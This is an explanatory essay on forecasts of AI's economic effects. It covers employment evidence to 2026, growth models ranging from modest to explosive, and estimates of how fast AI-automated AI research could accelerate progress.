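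One old forecast that Muehlhauser lists shows how large the error could be. In 1967 someone predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. This must mean nuclear power, since ordinary power stations there already had many times 3,700 megawatts of capacity. Nuclear capacity did grow greatly, but by 2000 the six countries that made up the Community in 1967 had roughly 90,000 megawatts, about a quarter of the forecast.

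These predictions still have not come true. Nuclear plants supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supply a little under 10% now. In a new technology's early decades, people cannot tell whether a predicted effect is late or will never come. A nuclear enthusiast in 1975 could have argued that nuclear power just needed more time, as electricity had in 1900.

### Mobile phones: too low by a factor of a hundred

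In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko agrees that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but names computers and wireless telephony as exceptions. According to the standard story about mobile phones, the telephone company AT&T asked the consulting firm McKinsey in the early 1980s how many people would use them by 2000, and McKinsey estimated about 900,000. By the end of 2000, the United States alone had more than 100 million subscribers.

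The forecast was for a fixed date, so its error was in the size of the effect. Mobile phones at the time were heavy and expensive and had poor batteries, and 900,000 may have been a reasonable guess at how many people would ever want phones like these. But the phones people bought in 2000 were a different product. A forecaster who estimates the effects of AI from the systems now on sale can make the same mistake.

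### Three forecasts about AI and work

In 2013 *The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations with more than a 70% probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from traits such as the dexterity, originality and social skill each job needs, and applied it to 702 occupations.

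Newspapers often reported this as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had written that machines *could* do these jobs, "perhaps over the next decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many would actually disappear. The United States had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013, but that doesn't refute a claim about what is technically possible.

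Frey and Osborne's estimate also treats everyone in an occupation alike. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks that individual workers do, and put the share of US jobs at high risk of automation at 9%. But Karger and colleagues say Frey and Osborne's framework is still the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to automation.

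In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended in autumn 2026.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that his remark had been too broad and that he had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

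That defence is fair about AI's abilities, but the advice to stop training radiologists was a forecast about jobs, and it needed two further assumptions. The first was that radiologists mostly read images, but they also choose scans, perform procedures and advise other doctors. The second was that demand would stay the same, but quicker and cheaper readings can lead doctors to order more scans.

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast period ends in May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% when Amodei spoke, so a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people.

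### What had changed by 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI and jobs. The paper uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. It measures changes from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
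|---|---|
| All | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–40 | +11% |
| Ages 22–25 | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

They find no sign of widespread job losses. But young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help them do the task.

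A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of these people are out of work, because people who switch occupations also widen the gap. A graduate who can't find a programming job and goes into nursing lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it opened before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it remains when they exclude technology firms, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A policy brief from the Stanford institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK. Karger and colleagues, however, cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard. Early-career employment fell there too, but the fall was not linked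 to whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

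For comparison with Amodei's forecast, the gap can be expressed as a share of the labour force. Roughly 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If half of them work in exposed occupations, which is probably an overestimate, a 19% gap amounts to about 1.4 million missing jobs. That is less than 1% of the labour force, even if AI caused the whole gap and nobody found other work.

The gap is growing by about half a percentage point a month, according to Fortune (2026). The published figures imply slightly slower growth, from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026. At that slower rate, the gap would reach about 36% in May 2030. That would be terrible for new graduates but would add less than two percentage points to unemployment. For Amodei to be right about 10% unemployment, the losses would have to speed up a great deal or spread to experienced workers, who so far show no comparable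 gap.

Figures on business use support the same conclusion. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey from late 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit was unchanged at 37%. That share includes companies reporting even tiny effects, and it relies on the companies' own judgment.

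### Small, or only late?

The low figures fit the view that AI's effects will always be modest. They fit about equally well the view that AI resembles electricity but has been widely available for only four years, so they should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of technologies with huge eventual effects have little visible effect on national statistics after four years, and that the same is true of 99% of minor technologies. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI's effects would eventually be huge should then lower it to about 48% if AI has had little visible effect after four years. The national statistics are much stronger evidence against forecasts of huge effects *by now*.

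One weakness of comparisons with electricity is that people choose it because it succeeded. Most of the technologies that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely also had small early effects, and many never had large ones. So although technologies with large effects normally start slowly, a slow start is not evidence that large effects will follow.

Slow adoption can also make a technology's effect smaller, if the effect is measured by yearly growth. Suppose a technology will eventually raise output by half. If that gain is spread over forty years, it adds about 1% a year to growth, which people could easily miss among wars, recessions and population changes. If it takes ten years, it adds about 4% a year, which would be obvious. Someone who expects a very large total effect and someone who expects no visible acceleration may disagree only about how long adoption will take.

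Better evidence would come from comparing firms that have reorganised their work around AI with those that have only bought subscriptions. Electricity benefited factories that owners had redesigned around it well before its effects showed in the national figures. If the reorganised firms do clearly better, the effects of AI are probably delayed. If they don't, and McKinsey's figure is still 37% after several more years of spreading use, the case for small effects becomes much stronger. Such comparisons are hard to do well, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn, because firms that adopt AI early differ from the others in many ways and may already have been growing faster.

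AI is also changing more than electric motors were when factories adopted them. Factory owners in 1900 already had a usable motor, and mostly needed cheaper power and new buildings. The AI that companies had when these surveys began could do far less than the AI of late 2026, and many companies are still building their work around older models. The current figures therefore measure what weaker systems did in workplaces that had barely reorganised. They are a reasonable guide to the next year or two, but a poor guide to the effects of machines that could outperform whole organisations.

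## Why do growth models give such different answers?

No data exist on machines that outperform whole organisations, so economists have to estimate their effects with models. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to infinite output by about 2060. Most of the models divide the economy's work into tasks, some of which machines will do. The results differ because economists make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over, whether doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and whether a richer economy can buy more workers and ideas.

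### Share of tasks times cost saving

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known low estimate. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which gives the gain to the whole economy when some tasks become cheaper:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took the inputs from earlier studies. AI could do or speed up tasks that account for about 20% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of GDP. In experiments on writing and customer support, AI saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the total cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The gain is then:

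0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu first estimates that AI would make productivity 0.66% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, which adds less than 0.07 percentage points to yearly growth. He then lowers the figure to 0.53%, because many of the remaining tasks are harder for AI to learn than the ones in the experiments.

Acemoglu's framework gives different answers when the inputs change. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his estimate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses the framework, and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Karger and colleagues report its result as a gain of 1.5% in productivity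 and GDP by 2035, and 3.7% by 2075.

These estimates describe AI much like the models of 2023 and 2024. They leave out better AI, new kinds of work and faster science. Acemoglu thought scientific breakthroughs were unlikely to matter much within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper about AI's overall effect on the economy can't set aside the most important channels in one sentence. Acemoglu was forecasting the effects of current systems over ten years, so the omission matters less than it would in a forecast about superintelligence. O'Neill and colleagues think much of the gap between high and low estimates arises because the high ones assume AGI while the low ones consider only recent models.

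The formula can also give a large answer. If AI could do half of all work at a fifth of its present cost, the gain would be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Spread over ten years, that is 3.4% a year on top of ordinary growth. But Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, and this would be a huge one.

### More output, more workers, more ideas

The case for explosive growth rests on the assumption that machines can replace people at nearly all work, including research. In today's economy, higher output pays for more machines but not for more people, and a firm that keeps adding machines to the same workforce gains less from each new one. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, higher output can pay for more of every input, and doubling every input should double output.

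Some of the new machine workers would do research. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used everywhere at once, so doubling the inputs would more than double output. Reinvesting the extra output would then increase the inputs by even more, and growth would keep getting faster.

Erdil and Besiroglu put this into a simple equation:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *K* is everything that investment can add to, including AI workers. If β is 1, doubling *K* doubles output at a given level of technology. Ideas get harder to find as research advances, and the best available estimate for the United States implies that doubling research inputs eventually raises *A* by only about 25% (2^0.32). With β at 1, doubling both *K* and research inputs would therefore eventually multiply output by about 2.5. Growth accelerates if β is greater than 0.68 (1 − 0.32).

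Each doubling of inputs in this model raises the growth rate by about 25%, so the next doubling takes about 80% as long. If the first one took ten years, the second would take eight and the third 6.4. An infinite number of doublings would take only 50 years in total, which is what economists mean by a "singularity". No real economy could get there, so the model is useful only for the period before something it leaves out starts to limit growth.

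Tom Davidson, who reviewed this argument in 2021, points out that growth did accelerate for much of history. Higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it.

Growth could be explosive even without new ideas, if machine workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if the cost of an AI that does one person's work were below:

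$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimated the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing in 2023 and a middling estimate of how much computation a human brain does. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, and many countries save more than that. With a brain estimate ten times higher, the AI would cost $150,000 and the whole of output would have to go into investment. But computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a factor of ten in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

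Other models reach similar conclusions. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson estimated that machine intelligence would raise growth from 4.3% a year to around 40%. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theoretical literature in 2020 and found models with outcomes ranging from moderately faster growth to infinite output in finite time. The results are more extreme in models where machines can more fully replace people in both production and research.

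Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if AI becomes sufficiently advanced. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at "about even". Karger and colleagues describe this as the chance of explosive growth *if* AI can broadly replace labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu define it as the chance that widespread automation happens by 2100 *and* explosive growth follows. The chance they give explosive growth if automation happens must therefore be above 50%, since they also have some doubt that it will happen.

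### How the slowest tasks limit output

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research. It also shows that essential tasks that resist automation can hold back growth even after machines have taken over nearly everything else. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the split between economists and AI researchers to these "weak links".

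How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. It is very high for two brands of petrol and zero for left and right shoes. When the elasticity between tasks is below 1, every task is essential, so no amount of software can make up for having no electricians.

The arithmetic is simplest at an elasticity of 0.5. If a share *p* of tasks becomes *m* times as productive, and people and machines stay in the tasks they already do, output rises by a factor of:

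1 / (*p*/*m* + (1 − *p*))

If 90% of tasks become ten times as productive, output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 5.3. If those tasks become infinitely productive, the 0.09 falls to zero and output rises by a factor of 1 / 0.1, or ten. By the same formula, a ten-hour job still takes one hour if a machine does nine of the hours instantly.

But once 90% of tasks take no effort, the people and machines that did them can move to the remaining 10%, giving those tasks ten times the resources. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output then rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

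| Rise in output, elasticity 0.5 | Nobody moves | People and machines move to the scarce tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks 10 times as productive | 5.3 times | 6.8 times |
| 90% of tasks unlimited | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% of tasks unlimited | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Every task 10 times as productive | 10 times | 10 times |
| Every task unlimited | No limit | No limit |

The hundredfold gain assumes that displaced office workers would be as good at the remaining jobs as the people already doing them. It also assumes that the amount of automated work would be unlimited, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computers in the world could then run at most 100 million simulated workers. And the gain would be explosive only if it came quickly. Growth would be about 30% a year if the gain took 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50.

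Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, measure tasks by their share of total costs, because nobody can observe the number of tasks in an economy. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks with a cost share *s*, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Cognitive work is a much larger target. Jones and Tonetti take it to be half of all labour, or a third of GDP, and use an elasticity of 0.3. Infinite productivity at everything a person could do remotely on a computer would then raise GDP by just 18% or 19%.

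That figure is very sensitive to the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 would give a gain of 50%, and one of 0.75 would more than triple GDP. The figure also assumes that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining human work and were as productive as the people already doing it, Jones and Tonetti's own elasticity would give a gain of about 48%, even before anyone built more machines.

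The evidence doesn't settle which elasticity to use. Economists have mostly measured substitution between labour and capital (machines and buildings), not between tasks. Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate is 0.4 to 0.5, while a review that Erdil and Besiroglu cite gives 0.45 to 0.87. In the formula for cognitive work, 0.45 gives a gain of 39% and 0.87 gives a fifteenfold increase. One reason to prefer low values is that the measured figures include firms switching tasks from people to machines, which makes labour and capital look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. But when people have decades to redesign how they work, they also find ways to rely less on a scarce task, and estimates from past data may understate this.

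### When the last human tasks disappear

These calculations treat the set of automated tasks as fixed. But the set grows, and Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much that growth has mattered. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in several parts of the US economy and estimate what share machines did in each year. Across private business, the estimated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculated that if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

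In their account, switching a task from a person to a machine brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Machines' productivity at a task has outgrown people's by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in private business and 9.5 points in the computer industry.

Jones and Tonetti use these two figures for two versions of the future. Automation speeds up research in both, and research speeds up automation.

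If the whole economy continues the private business trend, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Economists' median forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey was much lower, at 3.5% growth in the late 2040s even if AI progresses rapidly.

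The two versions lie on opposite sides of a threshold. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than about 1.75% a year. They put the rate at 1.7% for private business and 4% for computers. The "business as usual" version therefore falls just short of an explosion, though its growth rate still climbs to 19% a year in the very long run.

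A small error in the 1.7% would put the economy on the other side of the line. The figure is based on a chatbot's answers, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". When they assumed that the chatbot's estimate of the automation rate was double the true rate, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business fell from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In the long run, growth depends even more on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Suppose 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia, always need a person. Unlimited automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do those tasks as well, growth explodes. In the slower version, the two paths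 look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures which one the economy was on.

Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones's historical evidence, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

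Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but disputes the dates. In the version of the model it discusses, the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. This objection is serious in the case of superintelligence, because both of Jones and Tonetti's versions extend past rates of automation, and a machine that could outthink large organisations would presumably find ways to automate tasks faster than people have.

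Several recent models let automation speed up in this way. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), production generates data, and data lets machines take on more tasks. Accumulating only data or only capital gives finite growth, but the two together make output infinite in finite time, even if people and machines complement each other at any given moment. Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, makes the share of tasks that AI can do depend on investment in computing, so growth pays for further automation. And *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. (Whether AI research could feed on itself that quickly is a separate question.)

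### If machines can do everything essential

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that even the last tasks can be automated. In this model, AGI means that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, though the amount may be so large that using people is cheaper.

Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, food and scientific knowledge. The rest is "supplementary" and might include live performance, hospitality and academic economics. As computing becomes abundant, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. People may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves, but this doesn't limit growth.

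Output then grows as fast as computing does, or faster if AI also does science:

growth of output = growth of computing × (1 + 1/β)

In this equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and is unrelated to the β above. Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, because that would require explosive growth in computing.

Restrepo rules out infinite output in finite time, but not the growth of 30% a year that Erdil and Besiroglu's view requires. Restrepo notes that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If it kept growing at that rate, and 1/β were 0.32, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, output would grow by about 40% a year. The true figure would probably be lower, since physical work also needs energy and machinery, which grow more slowly than computing.

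The remaining difference is whether the growth of computing depends on economic output. Restrepo takes it as given. If higher output instead pays for more computing, which in turn raises output, growth accelerates.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the first assumption instead. If there is even one essential physical task that machines cannot do at any cost, the economy will still need human labour, no matter how much computing power it has.

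| Model | Result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.66% higher after ten years | AI affects under 5% of GDP and cuts costs there by 14% |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business trend | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Tasks pass to machines at the historical rate, and substitute poorly |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry trend | Infinite income by about 2060 | All machines improve as fast as computers, and no task needs people forever |
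| Restrepo | Output grows in line with computing | Machines can do all essential work, and growth in computing is fixed from outside |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% a year or more | Machines replace people at nearly everything, and output buys more of them |

### Land, energy, rules and demand

Critics of the explosive models object that investment can't increase every input. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create land or natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation shows how large this constraint would have to be to stop growth from accelerating. If land and resources earn a tenth of all income, β is 0.9. Doubling every other input would then multiply output by 1.87 directly and raise it another 25% through better technology. Output would reach 2.3 times its original level, more than doubling, so growth would still accelerate.

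That calculation assumes that land's share of income stays at a tenth. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share rises as they become plentiful, and land increasingly limits growth. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics rarely say how high the limit is. An economy growing by 30% a year becomes ten times larger in about nine years, so a limit at a thousand times today's output would not prevent explosive growth, while a limit at twice today's output would. They accept that energy and land are real sources of uncertainty.

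O'Neill and colleagues see the environment more as a reason to avoid such growth than as a barrier to it. They expect the scale of activity to overwhelm any savings from more efficient factories, because efficiency tends to lead people to produce and consume more.

Governments could also slow growth. Training advanced AI takes large, visible data centres, which are easy to regulate, and laws could keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. A country that dropped restrictions while others kept them would gain enormously, and the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, which makes rules harder to enforce. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. Smugglers defeated the bans between the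 1780s and 1840s, and Parliament repealed them.

The English example shows that it is hard to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but regulation at home could limit output without banning AI. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, reserving a small share of essential ones for people is enough to limit output severely, and professions have often won that kind of protection. But countries without such rules would grow faster, which would create pressure on other countries to relax theirs.

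Demand might also run out, because people may prefer human therapists and waiters or may have enough already. Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans would last once AI is very good, and asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Where the preference does last, the work is often supplementary, so the economy can grow without more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu add that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude, without any new products. But if AI's owners received nearly all the income, raising everyone's living standard that far would depend on redistribution.

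### What GDP would miss

Even a correct GDP forecast could give a poor idea of how much AI had changed the world, because GDP measures what people pay and AI may make many things nearly free. Statisticians correct for falling prices only if they recognise the cheap product as a version of the expensive one. Suppose a $2 AI consultation replaces a $200 visit to the doctor, leaving the patient $198 to spend on something else. If statisticians treat the consultation as the same service at a lower price, real output of medical care stays the same. If they treat it as a new product, the figures show $200 less medical care and $2 more software.

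Jones and Tonetti's model shows a small gain from free software because people in it have little use for more software unless they also get more of everything else, not because of a measurement error of this kind. But the model has a fixed list of tasks, and progress consists of better ways to do them. That fits farming, where people have always had to till the soil, better than it fits a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which nobody can buy today at any price. Conversable Economist suggests that such gains in health could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

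GDP can also overstate AI's benefits. It counts a new data centre as output as soon as it's built, and doesn't subtract the value that chips lose as they age. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines lost 30% of their value every year, explosive growth would require people to save about 40% of output. GDP could then soar while much of the increase went into replacing worn-out computers.

GDP also doesn't show who gets the income. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the gains. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income also falls towards zero, but total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce now. Wages could fall below that level if workers had to compete with the AI economy for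 land and energy.

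## Could AI research that feeds on itself make the change much faster?

Unlike other work that AI might automate, AI research produces better AI. If AI did the research, each improvement could speed up the search for the next one. This feedback loop, called an intelligence explosion, is the main reason to expect decades of technical progress within a few years. AI researchers disagree about it in surveys. Whether it would happen depends on a few quantities, some of which researchers have begun to measure.

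### From Good's argument to recent models

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is. Genewein and colleagues use the word to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, so a company where people and AI build the next AI together would count as recursive self-improvement.

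Much of Good's argument is true by definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But we can't work out from the definition how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to build.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers set out the argument in steps. People build AI as intelligent as themselves, which leads to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the best human minds as those are beyond a mouse. Chalmers allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt any step. The last step requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If instead a machine 10% better than people designed one 5% better than itself, which designed one 2.5% better again, and so on, the process could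 continue forever without producing a machine more than about 21% better than people.

Later writers replaced "intelligence" with things that are easier to count. Sceptics often object that chip factories take years to build, so Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed and all the progress came from better software. They define software as everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools that surround a model. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also count growth in computing power, and argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

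Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI can improve AI: it can write better code and designs, it can produce data that makes the next model better, and many copies can specialise and work together. The second already works in narrow fields. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games. But they think the process could also stall quickly, and that its dynamics are poorly understood.

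A full explosion needs all of the following:

- AI can do essentially all the work of AI research.
- Companies let it do that work, and nobody stops them.
- Ideas don't get harder to find so quickly that each gain slows down the next.
- Experiments and training runs don't hold the research back.
- Improvement continues until AI is far beyond human level.

One of the conditions, what companies and governments allow, is a matter of choice. The others are empirical, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. There is some data on how quickly ideas get harder to find, but almost none on where the improvement would end.

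### When does progress speed up?

The usual model describes the growth of software with one equation:

d*S*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

Here *S* is the level of software, or how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and *R* is research effort. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress at λ = 1 but multiplies it by only 1.4 at λ = 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, a fixed team of researchers achieves a smaller percentage gain each year.

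If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in step with *S*, because software that is twice as good gives the company twice as many researchers. The growth rate of software is then proportional to:

*S*^(λ−β)

The growth rate of software rises over time if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, if *r* is 2, then β is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. If *r* is 0.7, then β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long.

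| *r* (with λ = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement, if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |

The one-month starting point is an assumption. Genewein and colleagues put the recent improvement in software at about threefold a year, or a doubling every seven and a half months. A first doubling in one month would require automation to have already made research about eight times faster.

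Because of that initial jump, software in this example improves about 45-fold in the first year even at *r* = 0.7, compared with threefold a year today. Whether the burst then fades or keeps accelerating depends on whether *r* is below or above 1. Above 1, the equation gives infinitely good software in a finite time (3.4 months at *r* = 2). Real progress would have to slow down at some point, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation.

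### How large is *r*?

When research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that image recognition software needed only one eighteenth as much computing power to run in 2017 as in 2012 for the same results, which means its efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort doubled every two years, *r* was 1.6, but if it doubled every year, *r* was 0.8. The estimate of *r* therefore depends as much on how people measure effort as on how they measure software.

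Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish (about 0.8) and computer vision (about 1.4). Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last when *r* is 0.4, and about three fifths as long when *r* is 3.6.

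Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. They give only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

These estimates have several weaknesses. The two Forethought papers are not independent, since Davidson and Houlden write that both draw heavily on the work by Besiroglu and colleagues. Most estimates measure effort by counting researchers, but those researchers also had far more computing power each year. If the extra computing power produced some of the progress, the researchers produced less of it, and the true *r* is lower than estimated. Measuring efficiency, meaning how little computing power software needs to do an old task, makes the estimates too low because it leaves out the new things that software learned to do.

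The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and the gains were fairly small. A value of 1.2 for the last few doublings is weak evidence about the tenth doubling from now, when the easiest improvements will be gone. Because the central value is so close to 1 and the range is so wide, the data are consistent with both a burst of progress that fades and one that accelerates.

### Many copies, running fast

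Automated researchers would also be numerous, whatever the value of *r*. Genewein and colleagues estimate how many AI systems people could run from the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on them has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and software has become about three times as efficient:

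1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every copy of today's AI running now, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people. Figures from MacAskill and Moorhouse, and from Eth and Davidson, imply even faster growth.

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because after a decade it would be about 9,500 times as high. The AI industry already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so that would be many times the world's current output. Even if spending stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

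Companies could use cheaper computing to run more copies of a model, run it faster or build a larger one, but they can't use the same chips for all three at once. More capable AI may also need more computing per copy. A thousand times as many researchers would make research less than a thousand times faster if they duplicated one another's work. At λ = 0.5, where the speed of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, they would make it about 32 times faster.

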